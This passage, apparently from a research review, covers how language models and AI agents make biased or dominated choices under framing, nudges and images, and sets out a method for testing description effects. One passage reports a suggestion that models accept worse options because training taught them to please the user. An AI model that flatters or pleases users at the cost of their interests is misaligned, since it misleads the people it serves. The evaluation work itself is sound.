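| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematical | 1,000 | 403 | 7 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B, conversational | 56 | 0.01 | 17 | 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 726 | 1,000 | 668 | 585 |
| Olmo-3-7B, conversational | 215 | 121 | 4.80 | 1.29 |
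| Olmo-3-7B, reasoning | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 466 |

When the odds were stated, the version trained for mathematical reasoning was more decisive in all three pairs. A low *β* does not necessarily mean that a model is guessing, because a model that always picked the first option would also have a low *β*.

Each reasoning version has been trained to reason and also reasons before it answers, so the pairs don't show which of the two matters. The Olmo pair suggests that training alone isn't enough. Its developers made the conversational version by training an early reasoning version further for conversation, and it ended up less decisive than the model it came from.

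The benefit also depends on how the question presents the odds. Every well-known model chose the option with the better average less often when it saw past results instead of percentages. The drop was moderate for reasoning models and sharp for conversational ones. Nearly all the open models shifted a lot, including those trained to reason. People chose the option with the better average more often. Some of these changes may be sensible, because a short history isn't the same information as the true odds. In the first pair, the averages differ by only 36 cents, and one extra win in 20 results raises option A's average by $5, so an accurate list of results can easily make the worse option look better.

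More information doesn't reliably make up for a lack of reasoning. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models that answer directly, letting them read cards with further details before choosing between a safe and a risky option. Across 18 combinations of model and number of cards, the gap in choices between gain and loss wordings became small in two, remained in ten and was unclear in six. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 percentage points. The study left out reasoning models because Ge and colleagues had found them largely insensitive to gains and losses, so it doesn't show how they respond when only the wording changes. The best evidence on that comes from other tasks, such as the life-or-death vote and the choice-price reversals, where models that reasoned more were also more consistent.

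### Copying what people do

Language models learn from text that people wrote, and much of it describes people choosing badly. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) tested whether models copy such choices even when they have no reason to. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, that exchange one for one. In half the runs, the models read that people preferred, for example, 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas, and in the other half they read the reverse. Each model then chose between a guaranteed amount in one currency and a lottery with an even chance of 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas.

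Since the currencies have the same value, the lottery always pays the equivalent of 10. A guaranteed 8 or 5 is therefore dominated, and a guaranteed 10 is worth the same as the lottery. In 37.5% of runs, the model took a guaranteed 10 if it was in the popular currency but not if it was in the other. In 17% of runs, it did the same with a guaranteed 5, giving up half the money.

People might prefer Tenits for some good reason the prompt doesn't mention, so Yechiam and Tarabeih ran a version in which people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Because 12 is more than 11, that preference isn't evidence that either currency is better. The models favoured Tenits about as strongly as before, and every GPT-4o run inferred in its written answer that people liked Tenits better. However, both versions began by saying of the currencies that people "tend to treat them differently", so a reader could take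 the examples as poor illustrations of a real preference.

Two further experiments used losses. The prompts described an invented study in which people accepted or rejected coin tosses that paid $6 on tails and cost between $2 and $7 on heads. One version said that people were reluctant to risk a loss, and another that they were eager to play. The models then made the same choices. Judging by its choices, Qwen2.5-72B gave losses 1.74 times as much weight as equal gains when the study reported reluctance, and about 0.94 times as much when it reported eagerness. GPT-4o's ratio changed less, from about 1.24 to 1.07. The number of participants in the study, 43 or 10,583, made almost no difference.

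GPT-4o also changed its choices after reading abstracts of real papers. Without an abstract, it gave losses 1.09 times the weight of gains. This ratio rose to 1.79 after it read that people give losses about twice the weight of gains, and was 1.04 after it read an abstract reporting hardly any difference. The researchers suggest that papers about human biases could become self-fulfilling when models read them. But the prompt told the models to answer using only the information in the abstract, so some of the change came from following that instruction.

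All these experiments describe the human behaviour in the prompt, so they show that a model will copy behaviour it has just read about, but not that its usual biases come from similar descriptions in its training text. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) offers more direct evidence. The researchers took two models that had completed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text, and trained each separately on two sets of instructions and answers, producing four models. The models' biases were more alike when they shared pretraining than when they shared instructions. Pretraining text therefore seems to shape a model's biases, though the comparison doesn't show which texts matter or whether the model copies the choices in them.

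### Good estimates and poor choices

A model might judge the odds correctly and still choose as if it hadn't. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, Zheng (2026) tested eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, on a task from research on human investors. In each round the model chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying $10, and a bad one 25%. The stock stayed the same for six rounds, and the model saw its result after every choice.

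If *p* is the probability that the stock is good, its chance of paying $10 is 0.25 + 0.5*p*, and its average payoff is

10*p* − 5.

The stock is worth more on average than the bond's $3 only when *p*, the probability that the stock is good, is above 80%. This probability starts at 50%. One $10 payment raises it to 75%, which makes the stock worth $2.50 on average, so the bond is still better. A second payment raises it to 90% and the stock's average to $4.

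Before each choice, the model looked at an image and described what memories it brought to mind. The images ranged from marriage proposals to losing sports teams, and the instructions said the images were unrelated to the investment. Zheng sorted them into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Moving up one group raised the share of choices that went to the stock by 1.68 percentage points, which Zheng scales up to 16.8 points over ten steps. The models' estimates of *p*, given at the end of each round, hardly changed with the images and averaged 49%, compared with a correct average of 50%.

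The memories the model described seem to have affected its choice more than the picture did. Among runs shown the same image, those that described happier memories chose the stock more often. Zheng also trained copies of GPT-4o mini on invented positive or negative text. The copy trained on good financial news chose the stock 59% of the time, against 34% for the copy trained on bad news. Even restaurant reviews had an effect. The copy trained on good reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, against 42% for the copy trained on bad ones.

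But the experiment doesn't show that the models had identified the best choice. Even with an estimate of *p*, they had to work out that the stock was worth buying only if *p* was above 0.8. They had to answer with the single word "stock" or "bond", which left no room to write out the calculation. The gap between their estimates and choices remained when Zheng removed the images, so the images can't be its only cause. The models bought the stock more often than their estimates justified, so caution can't explain the gap, but risk-seeking could.

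Timing also explains part of the contrast. The models chose soon after describing the image, but gave their estimates later, once they had seen the stock's result. When Zheng asked for the estimates immediately after the image, the image had a small effect on the estimates too.

The GPT-5.4 models responded less to the images, and their choices fitted their estimates better. Another experiment by Zheng, with older models, points to difficulty with calculation. Each problem came either as a lottery or as a risk-free sum with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o misjudged both in the same way, overvaluing some and undervaluing others, much as people do with lotteries. Because it made the same mistakes when there was no risk, those mistakes probably don't reflect an attitude to risk. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was close to the correct value in both.

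### When the judgement changes too

In other experiments, wording changed the model's assessment as well as its choice. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report from an association of investment professionals, describes a test of nine OpenAI models. Each model received 900 prompts about ten investment scenarios, with the same figures stated in either positive or negative terms. The wording most strongly and consistently affected assessments of client retention and drawdown (how far an investment has fallen from its peak). EconoTimes' *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026) gives one example, in which a firm was described as either keeping 77% of its clients in a year or losing 23%.

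These facts are equivalent, so the difference in scores is a framing effect in the strict sense. Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce it, which suggests that the models weren't biased because they didn't know about the bias. But the models scored information rather than choosing between options, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have picked a worse investment.

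In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), seven models also gave a different recommendation in 32.4% of cases when the same probabilities were described as losses instead of gains. Nearly all the changes were to or from "uncertain", so the models rarely reversed their advice. On average, each model rated the risk higher after the loss wording.

Counting a model's choices can miss an effect of wording when the model strongly favors one option. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) examines Jev, which returns a probability of choosing each option. In one version of a choice between a certain and a risky outcome, Jev chose the certain outcome in all 1,000 answers, whether the outcomes were described as gains or losses. But the loss wording lowered its probability of choosing the risky option by an average of 10.7 percentage points. Loss wording usually has the opposite effect on people,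 making them more likely to choose the risky option.

### Labels and defaults

Agents also have to use pages that sellers have designed to influence buyers. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, sent 3,600 agents to a mock online grocery to shop for a meal with the user's friends. Each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories. In some runs, the shop had already selected one product in each pair. In others, it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. The experimenters varied which product was preselected or labelled, so agents would choose that product half the time if the preselection or label had no effect.

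| How often agents bought the product | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Labelled as having the highest satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

On average, reasoning made agents less likely to accept a product just because the shop had preselected it, and slightly more likely to follow the satisfaction label, but models differed widely. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 84% of the time without reasoning and 48% with it, which is about chance level. GPT-5.4 mini followed the label 91% of the time without reasoning and 99% with it.

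Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which influences work on agents without making them more robust. The result for preselected products supports part of this, since even agents that reasoned kept most of them. But the result for the label is a weakness only if agents should ignore the label. Like a best-seller claim, the label can be a good reason to buy, especially for an agent that has no instructions about what the user likes. An agent that reasons more may notice that the label is useful.

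An older experiment has the same difficulty. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models choose between baskets of prizes in a game. The contents were hidden, and players lost points for each number they uncovered. When the game offered one basket as a default, people chose it 88% of the time, while GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3-mini chose it almost every time. Since o3-mini is a reasoning model, this looks like evidence against the idea that reasoning training protects models from such influences.

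Taking the default was a good strategy because it was always the basket with the most prizes. O3-mini earned about 180 points per game with a default and 159 without one, and people with a default earned about 175. Suggestions that came after a model had picked a basket were more harmful. The game proposed another basket and revealed its largest number for free. All the models sometimes switched to a worse basket, which they couldn't tell was worse because most of its contents were hidden. O3-mini took only 15% of these late suggestions, compared with 34% for people. Cherep and colleagues suggest that models may accept suggestions because training on human ratings has taught them to please the user, but they didn't test this.

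### Where the explanations conflict

The models that Ge and colleagues tested did not choose as people do, which is evidence against the idea that models mainly copy people. Among the best-known models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched human choices most closely, with a correlation of only 0.42. The copying explanation could still hold if models copy what people *write* about choices and writers dwell on striking mistakes. That would explain why a model can show a human bias more strongly than people do. It would also make the explanation harder to test, because almost any bias appears somewhere in a model's training text.

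There is evidence that biases come from pretraining and that later training for mathematics removes them. Both could be true, because *Planted in Pretraining* compared two sets of ordinary instructions, neither of which was meant to teach a model to work through problems at length. Pretraining might determine which mistakes a model tends to make, while reasoning lets it avoid some of them.

If a model reasons about what each option is worth, only informative cues should influence its choice. The grocery results fit this pattern fairly well, but Claude Sonnet 5's "price to win" bids don't, because the model reasoned carefully about the wrong kind of auction, and reasoning can't correct a misunderstanding of the question.

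Zheng's explanation requires the model's judgement to stay the same while its choice changes. This happened with images, but the CFA Institute's scores and the risk ratings in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* changed with the wording. One possible reason is that Zheng's models could check their estimates against a record of results, while there is no set correct score for a firm that keeps 77% of its clients.

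### How closely the human theories fit

A reasoning model that calculates averages simplifies the options before comparing them, which resembles the editing stage in prospect theory. The training experiments with G+ and G− showed that people don't do this reliably even after a lesson. The frontier reasoning models did it almost every time when the question stated the odds, perhaps because arithmetic is so easy for them.

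No theory of how people value gambles includes anything like a model's copying of human choices. The closest human equivalent is social proof, the habit of assuming that a popular choice is a good one. Copying can't explain where the biases began, because people had to make biased choices before a model could learn from them.

Zheng compares the effect of images to theories of human memory, in which a picture brings to mind similar experiences that affect the next decision. The model resembles people who chose G− less closely, because those people's beliefs mostly agreed with their choices. Xia and colleagues' idea that people imagine a few results doesn't fit well either, because a model that used the same imagined results to judge the stock and to choose it would have changed its estimates along with its choices.

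Halimeh and colleagues borrow the distinction between quick, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, but say they don't claim that models have two such systems. Line-by-line attention is another possible comparison, since a satisfaction label creates a striking difference on one line, as $90 against $14 does in G− and G+. Line-by-line attention can't explain why some agents prefer whichever product comes first, because that preference appears even when every line is the same.

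## How should a test for description-induced dominated choices be built?

Few experiments with language models offer the same dominated option under two descriptions. To measure a description effect, a tester needs pairs of options in which one provably dominates the other, two descriptions of each pair that state the same facts, and enough answers to tell a real difference from chance. The procedure has seven steps:

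1. State what the agent is trying to achieve.
2. Generate new pairs of options and check by computer that one dominates the other.
3. Describe each pair in a transparent form and a masked form.
4. Balance the order of the options and their labels.
5. Ask each question several times, in a fresh session each time.
6. Ask separately which option is likelier to pay more.
7. Move the pairs into a realistic task in which the agent uses tools.

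### Stating the objective

The prompt has to state an objective, because a choice is only a mistake relative to some standard. A prompt about two gambles could specify that the user will receive whatever the chosen gamble pays, wants as much money as possible, and will never find out what the other gamble would have paid. The last condition removes fear of regret as a reason to choose the dominated gamble. The life-or-death vote that Wang and Zhang gave to 82 models had no stated objective, so we can't tell which votes were mistakes.

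The prompt shouldn't include an instruction to maximise the average payoff. That instruction would give the agent a method, and the test should show whether it finds one for itself. The prompt also doesn't need to include the user's attitude to risk, because the dominant gamble is better for both cautious and bold people.

### Generating a pair and proving dominance

Birnbaum's recipe is easy to automate. A program starts with a root gamble, say a 12% chance of £15 and an 88% chance of £88. It makes the better gamble, G+, by raising the prize from £15 to £18 on 5 of the 12 percentage points, and the worse one, G−, by lowering the prize from £88 to £82 on 6 of the 88 points.

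| | Lowest prize | Middle prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | 7% chance of £15 | 5% chance of £18 | 88% chance of £88 |
| G− | 12% chance of £15 | 6% chance of £82 | 82% chance of £88 |

The program then adds up the chance of winning each amount or more.

| Amount | G+: chance of winning at least this | G−: chance of winning at least this |
|---|---|---|
| £15 | 100% | 100% |
| £18 | 93% | 88% |
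| £82 | 88% | 88% |
| £88 | 88% | 82% |

A pair of gambles, G+ and G−, passes only if G+'s figure is never lower than G−'s and is higher at least once. Rounding can make a computer treat two equal decimals as different, so storing chances as whole numbers of tickets out of 100 is safer. G+ pays £79.39 on average and G− pays £78.88, a difference of 51 pence.

The program should also check that the pair could mislead someone. With its standard settings, the TAX model values G− at £58.10 and G+ at £43.80, so a chooser who weights branches the way people seem to would choose G−, the worse gamble.

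### Why the pairs have to be new

Birnbaum's original pair has been in print since the 1990s, so a model's training data may include both the gambles and the explanation of why people get them wrong. The model might then reproduce the correct choice from that text, or it might repeat the choice that most people make.

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested language models on famous psychology experiments, using both the textbook versions and versions with the same structure but invented content. In one experiment, several other speakers give the same wrong answer before the model replies. When the prompt named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B went along with the others 46% of the time in the textbook version and 4% of the time in the invented one.

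Rewording an old problem may not be enough to rule out prior knowledge of it. According to *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), paraphrasing deals with questions that a model has memorised word for word, but only new material can detect knowledge that the model has absorbed more diffusely. Rewording a classic problem can also change the answers a lot. In *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), one model scored 2.8% on the trolley problem, a famous moral dilemma, with the classic wording and 100% with an equivalent story.

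A check for memorisation needs its own control. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) tested whether GPT-6 Luna and Jev could pick out the original version of a text from among altered ones. Both did better than chance, but they did equally well with unpublished texts, so they were probably responding to style. With gambles, the tester can compare the violation rate for Birnbaum's original pair with the rate for new pairs built from the same recipe. Any published pair, including the one above, can end up in training text, so each round of testing needs new pairs.

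New items can come from an automated search as well as from the recipe. Mullainathan and Rambachan trained a neural network on people's choices in nearly 10,000 lottery problems, then had a program search for problems in which the network's predictions contradicted expected utility theory. New participants violated the theory on those problems about as often as people do on the classic ones. A tester could search in the same way for pairs that a particular language model is likely to get wrong. Because the search selects for likely errors, the violation rate on those pairs would be a poor guide to how often the model errs in general.

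### Writing two forms of the same pair

The three-prize listing above is the masked form. For the transparent form, the program splits the branches until both gambles have the same chances.

| | 7% | 5% | 6% | 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G+ | £15 | £18 | £88 | £88 |
| G− | £15 | £15 | £82 | £88 |

G+ now visibly pays £3 more in one column, £6 more in another and the same in the rest. The program can verify that merging the branches with equal prizes gives back the masked form. In TAX, this change alone reverses the ranking, with G+ at £50.00 and G− at £48.10. *CogBias* (2026) uses the same design for other biases. Each item has one version with the suspected influence and a matched version without it, and the researchers can compute the right answer.

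A test should word each form in more than one way, because an effect found with a single wording might come from one odd phrase. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, turned 756 sets of facts into 54,756 questions about law, medicine, finance and robotics. They gave a model credit for a set only if it answered every version correctly, and found that models with high average accuracy could still score close to zero. A tester could likewise present each form as sentences, as a table and as a list of tickets. The tester could also ask which gamble to take in half the questions and which to turn down in the other half. This reverses the correct answer without changing the gambles, so it exposes a model that names whichever gamble stands out.

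All the wordings must convey the same facts. The lung-cancer problem failed to do this for some readers, who added up death figures that were already cumulative. The tester can check for such misreadings by asking the model, in a separate session, to list each gamble's prizes and their chances. If the list is wrong, the model has misread the description, and its choice is poor evidence about dominance.

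The split form also has more lines than the masked one, which might itself affect choices. An experiment by Bernheim and Sprenger, described by Dong and Mononen, separates the effect of an extra line from the effect of an extra prize. To use the same control with the new pair, the tester would offer G+ against a copy that lists its 88% chance of £88 as two 44% chances of £88. A second version of the copy would change those two prizes to £87.50 and £88.50. If only the second version changes the model's choices, the model is responding to the number of different prizes rather than the number of lines.

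### Order, labels and fresh sessions

Some models choose largely by position. In *Seeing Is Locating*, GPT-6 Luna picked the first option in 97% of queries, compared with 51% for Jev. Each item should therefore appear in four versions, so that G+ appears in each position under each label. Neutral labels such as K and M are better than 1 and 2, which suggest a ranking.

Balancing the order stops it from favouring either gamble, but it can't recover the comparisons that the model never made. Suppose a model takes the first option without comparing in a share *f* of sessions, and has a violation rate of *v* in the others. Its overall violation rate is

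*f*/2 + (1 − *f*)*v*.

Suppose a model chooses by position, without comparing the gambles, in a fraction *f* of sessions. If each gamble comes first equally often, these sessions add *f*/2 to both the masked and the transparent violation rates. Subtracting the transparent rate from the masked rate cancels *f*/2, but the measured description effect is still only (1 − *f*) times its proper size. For example, if *f* is 60% and the model's violation rates when it does compare are 70% masked and 10% transparent, the tester will observe 58% and 34%, an effect of 24 points instead of 60. A model that always takes the first option will show no description effect. Testers can detect position-based choice by reporting the violation rate separately for sessions with the dominated gamble first and sessions with it second.

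Every question should start a new conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Otherwise the model can copy its previous answer or improve with practice, as people did in the 2016 experiment by Birnbaum and colleagues.

The prompt shouldn't name the effect being tested either. Bose gave gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, a classic choice between a safe and a risky option, worded as either gains or losses. The wording shifted the share of safe choices by 2 percentage points when the prompt presented the task as routine, and by 62 points when the prompt named the effect.

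*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) advises against setting the temperature to zero to stop answers from varying. If a model would choose the dominated gamble in 51% of sessions for one pair and 49% for another, a temperature of zero turns these nearly equal rates into 100% and 0%. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, this change triples the variance between questions. The tester should use the same temperature the agent will use when deployed.

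### Asking which gamble is likelier to pay more

Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked people which gamble they preferred and which was more likely to give a better outcome. With a model, it is better to ask the second question in separate sessions, because it might prompt a calculation that changes the choice. The question should also specify one independent draw from each gamble. For the new pair, G+ then pays more 16.4% of the time, G− pays more 10.6% of the time, and they tie in the remaining 73%. With independent draws, the dominant gamble is always more likely to pay the higher amount, so a program can mark the answers.

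For some filler questions, the preferred option should differ from the one more likely to pay more. For example, between £30 for certain and a 40% chance of £100, the certain £30 is more likely to pay more, but the gamble pays £10 more on average. A model that picks the gamble as more likely to pay more is probably just choosing the option with the higher average.

### Moving the pair into a task with tools

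Bare gambles may show no effect, because some models treat them as arithmetic. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5 nano chose a gamble over a sure amount 99.9% of the time when the gamble had the higher average payoff and 0.2% of the time when it had the lower. GPT-4o mini did so 83% and 54% of the time. A model like GPT-5 nano would probably choose G+ in either form. In a real task, however, an agent has to collect the figures and notice that it needs to do a calculation.

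Suppose an agent buys refurbished phones for a dealer who resells them at fixed prices. Two suppliers charge the same for a phone picked at random from their stock. One supplier's page says that 88% of its phones are like new and resell for £88, 5% have a cracked screen and resell for £18, and 7% are fit only for parts and resell for £15. The other's page says that 82% are like new, 6% are scratched and resell for £82, and 12% are fit only for parts. These two pages describe G+ and G− in masked form. In the transparent form, both pages use the same four groups.

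| Out of every 100 phones | Better supplier | Worse supplier |
|---|---|---|
| 82 phones | £88 each | £88 each |
| 6 phones | £88 each | £82 each |
| 5 phones | £18 each | £15 each |
| 7 phones | £15 each | £15 each |

The agent opens the pages, may use a calculator, and places an order. The tester should record which pages it opened, to distinguish a failure to search, where the agent never saw the better supplier's page, from a misjudged comparison. Both forms should take the same number of clicks.

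In a second version, the agent buys a whole batch of 100 phones in exactly these proportions. The batches are worth £7,939 and £7,888, so choosing the worse supplier costs the dealer £51. The description is the same, but no risk remains, so neither caution nor regret can justify the worse choice.

For a treatment decision, the prizes could become the number of symptom-free days in the next 90 days, with the same cost and side effects for both treatments. The treatments need invented names, since information about real drugs might otherwise affect a model's choice.

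### Adding a paired decision

A program can also generate new versions of Tversky and Kahneman's paired decisions by picking an amount *z*, a chance *p* and a small loss *k*, then filling in this table.

| | Certain option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | gain *pz* − *k* | chance *p* of gaining *z* |
| Second decision | lose (1 − *p*)*z* | chance 1 − *p* of losing *z* |

Taking the certain gain and the gamble on the loss gives the same probabilities as taking the gamble on the gain and the certain loss, but each outcome is worse by *k*. With *z* = £600, *p* = 30% and *k* = £4, a test could present the decisions to a company's agent as two unrelated disputes. A supplier offers to settle a refund claim for £176, or the company can go to arbitration with a 30% chance of receiving £600. A customer offers to drop a complaint for £420, or the company can go to arbitration with a 70%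 chance of paying £600.

| Combination | 30% chance | 70% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Settle the refund, arbitrate the complaint | gain £176 | lose £424 |
| Arbitrate the refund, settle the complaint | gain £180 | lose £420 |

In the masked form, the disputes arrive as separate messages, and the agent must read both before it answers either. In the transparent form, it chooses from a list of the four combined results. An agent that answers at random will pick the dominated combination a quarter of the time in both forms, so guessing alone produces no description effect. An agent that compares expected values will avoid the dominated combination without combining the decisions, because a 30% chance of £600 has an expected value of £180, more than the £176 on offer.

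### Calculating the description effect

If *mᵢ* is the violation rate for item *i* in the masked form and *tᵢ* is the rate in the transparent form, the description effect over *n* items is

(1/*n*) × the sum of (*mᵢ* − *tᵢ*).

The next table has invented results for eight items, each asked in 20 fresh sessions per form.

| Item | Dominated choices, masked | Dominated choices, transparent | Difference |
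|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 80 points |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 75 points |
| 3 | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 60 points |
| 4 | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 50 points |
| 5 | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 30 points |
| 6 | 4 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 points |
| 7 | 3 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 10 points |
| 8 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 points |
| All | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

The description effect averages 40 points across the eight items. To estimate its precision, the tester should treat the items, rather than the 320 calls to the model, as the independent observations, because the 20 answers to one question resemble one another and a new set of items could give quite different results. The effect has a standard deviation of 30.6 points across items, so the standard error of the average is 30.6/√8, or 10.8 points. With eight items, a 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either way, from 14 to 66 points.

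Treating all 320 calls as independent would give an interval from 32 to 48 points, about a third as wide. Miller found an error of the same size in a real reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Buecheler and colleagues' audit of shopping agents ran more than 113,000 trials but used only six pairs of products in each category. They calculated their intervals by resampling product pairs instead of trials, and warn that even those intervals may be too narrow with so few pairs.

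Repeating each question more times narrows the interval only slightly. In the example, asking each question 1,000 times instead of 20 would narrow it from 26 points either way to about 24. Using about 40 items with a similar spread would narrow it to 10 points either way. Versions of the same gamble, such as the tickets and the phones, should count as one item.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides free software that resamples whole items and estimates how many items a test needs. It also includes a permutation test, which calculates how often the average would be at least as far from zero as the observed one if each item's difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. Eight items allow 256 combinations of signs, and only 4 give an average at least 40 points from zero, a probability of 1.6%. A tester who compares many models should also correct for the number of comparisons.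 When Chandrahas made this correction for a published ranking of nine models, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models could have been due to chance.

### Separating slips from preferences

Some dominated choices are slips. A person can press the wrong button, and a model's answers vary because it draws them partly at random. The true-and-error model uses repeated questions to estimate how many violations are slips. It assumes that the chooser has a true preference on each item, which stays the same when the question comes up again, and gives the opposite answer with probability *e*. Slips are independent, and *e* is below one half. If *p* is the share of items on which the chooser truly prefers the dominated option, the possible results of asking twice have these probabilities:

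| Answers | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dominated option both times | *p*(1 − *e*)² + (1 − *p*)*e*² |
| Dominated option once | 2*e*(1 − *e*) |
| Dominated option neither time | *pe*² + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)² |

The middle row doesn't contain *p*, because mixed answers require exactly one slip whichever option the chooser prefers. So we can work out *e* from the mixed answers alone.

Suppose a tester asks about 200 items twice each. The chooser takes the dominated option both times on 60 items, once on 32 and neither time on 108. These are invented figures. The raw violation rate is (2 × 60 + 32)/400, or 0.38. Mixed answers make up 16% of the total, so *e*(1 − *e*) = 0.08, which gives

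*e* = (1 − √(1 − 4 × 0.08))/2 = 0.088.

The raw rate equals *p*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *p*)*e*, so

*p* = (0.38 − 0.088)/(1 − 2 × 0.088) = 0.354.

The estimated true violation rate is thus 35.4%, slightly below the raw 38%. Slips pull any rate towards 50%, so correcting for them moves the estimate away from 50%. Among the untrained people whom Quispe-Torreblanca and colleagues asked twice about G+ and G−, the correction raised the rate from 66% to 72%. *TEMAP2.R* (Birnbaum and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2018) presents a free program that fits the model and gives intervals for its estimates.

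Similar raw rates can result from different behaviour. *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency* (Birnbaum and Bahra, 2012) illustrates this with two invented people who each answer a pair of equivalent questions in 20 rounds.

| | Dominated both times | Dominated once | Neither time | Raw rate | Estimated *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jane | 2 rounds | 9 rounds | 9 rounds | 33% | 0.34 |
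| Joe | 4 rounds | 4 rounds | 12 rounds | 30% | 0.11 |

Jane is so inconsistent that slips alone would produce about two double violations, the number she has. Slips would produce fewer than one for Joe, so he seems to have truly preferred the dominated gamble in about a quarter of the rounds. In the real experiments, 67 of 102 students had more rounds in which they chose the dominated gamble twice than rounds in which they avoided it twice.

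### When all the repeats come from one model

If 200 people each answer one item twice, *p* is the share of people who prefer the dominated option, but if one model answers 200 items twice, *p* is the share of items on which it prefers that option, and describes only that model. Bose points out that repeated answers from one model are much more alike than answers from a group of people, so they can't stand in for a population. Testing a claim about language models in general therefore requires many models.

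A slip also means something different for a model. A model has no memory between fresh sessions, so its answers to a repeated question are independent draws with the same probability. If the tester repeats a single item and the model chooses the dominated option 40% of the time, the formulas give *e* = 0.4 and *p* = 0, as if the model had no true violations. For any rate above 50%, they give *p* = 1. The raw rate is therefore the only useful figure when testing one model on one item.

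With many items, the estimate depends on the assumption that slips are equally likely on all of them. The 60, 32 and 108 items above could also come from a model that always chose the dominated option on 44 items, never chose it on 92, and had a 50% chance of choosing it on 64. Two answers per item can't distinguish this from a true rate of 35.4% with occasional slips. Ten answers per item could, because those 64 items would cluster around five dominated choices out of ten.

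Researchers who study people check the true-and-error model by testing whether the two kinds of mixed answer are equally common. When an AI agent gets identical prompts in fresh sessions, the two kinds will be equally common apart from chance, so this check is uninformative. Swapping the order of the options between the two sessions allows a different check. The true-and-error model allows mixed answers on at most half the items, but an agent that always takes the first option will give mixed answers on all of them.

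The raw rate is still the right basis for calculating how much an agent's mistakes harm the user, whatever the corrected rate is, because slips harm the user too.

### Faults that distort the result

Each fault in the next table tends to push the measured description effect in a particular direction.

| Fault | Likely distortion | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The model has seen the items before | Too small if it recalls the right answer, too large if it repeats the usual human one | Compare published pairs with new ones |
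| The prompt names the experiment | Often too large | Present the task as routine |
| The model chooses by position | Too small, and zero if it always does so | Report results separately for each order |
| The two forms state different facts | Usually too large | Have the model list the prizes and chances |
| The prompt asks for the highest average | Too small | State only that more money is better |
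| All questions share one conversation | Usually too small, as the model learns or repeats itself | Start a fresh session each time |
| The analysis counts calls as independent | None, but the interval is too narrow | Use items as the units |
| The model refuses some questions | Either direction | Count refusals and calculate bounds |

Refusals need particular care when a test involves treatment decisions, because a model may decline to give medical advice more often in one form than in the other. In an experiment where gpt-oss-120B divided points between groups of people, Bose found refusal rates from zero to 24% depending on the prompt. The software at first recorded these refusals as unreadable answers because it searched for straight apostrophes and the refusals contained curly ones.

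Dropping refusals from the calculation assumes that the model would have answered those questions like the rest. Reporting the range of possible results is safer. Suppose the model refuses 30 of 200 masked questions and chooses the dominated option in 102 of the other 170, a rate of 60%. If it had answered all 200, the rate would have been between 51% and 66%. If the model chooses the dominated option in 10% of the transparent questions and refuses none of them, the description effect is between 41 and 56 percentage points.

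## What does a dominated choice reveal about an AI agent?

Suppose an agent takes the dominated option 45% of the time in the masked form and 5% of the time in the transparent form. It has clearly made mistakes on those items, but the evidence that it will also waste its user's money elsewhere is much weaker.

### The case for the test

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) recommends consistency tests for language models because these tests need no answer key and no knowledge of what a model prefers. A dominance test does not require knowing what the model prefers either, and it also catches errors that a model makes consistently, which consistency tests miss.

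Experiments with dominated options also avoid a criticism that weakens many framing experiments. In *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual case against framing effects relies on two unstated assumptions: that a rational person can rank every pair of options, and that both descriptions give her the same information. The first assumption fails for a shopper who values a hat at somewhere between $10 and $20 but has no exact figure in mind. If she buys it for $15 after reading one description and refuses it after reading another, neither choice is worse by her own values. They note that the dominance principle needs neither assumption. Even without an exact value for the hat, the shopper has good reason to pay $14 for it instead of $15.

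A tester can also measure how much money the agent loses, which a count of its mistakes doesn't show. In the audit by Buecheler and colleagues, the claim of low stock swayed more of GPT-4o's choices at equal prices than the "keep it" wording did, but the "keep it" wording could offset a far larger price difference.

Finally, whoever writes the descriptions can cause an agent to choose a dominated option. A seller can reword a listing in minutes, whereas profiting from narrow bracketers would take some planning.

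### What a 5% premium costs in a year

A 5% premium is a reasonable example because it falls within the 2.3–8.0% range that Buecheler and colleagues found for GPT-4o when only the wording of a description changed. The other figures here are invented.

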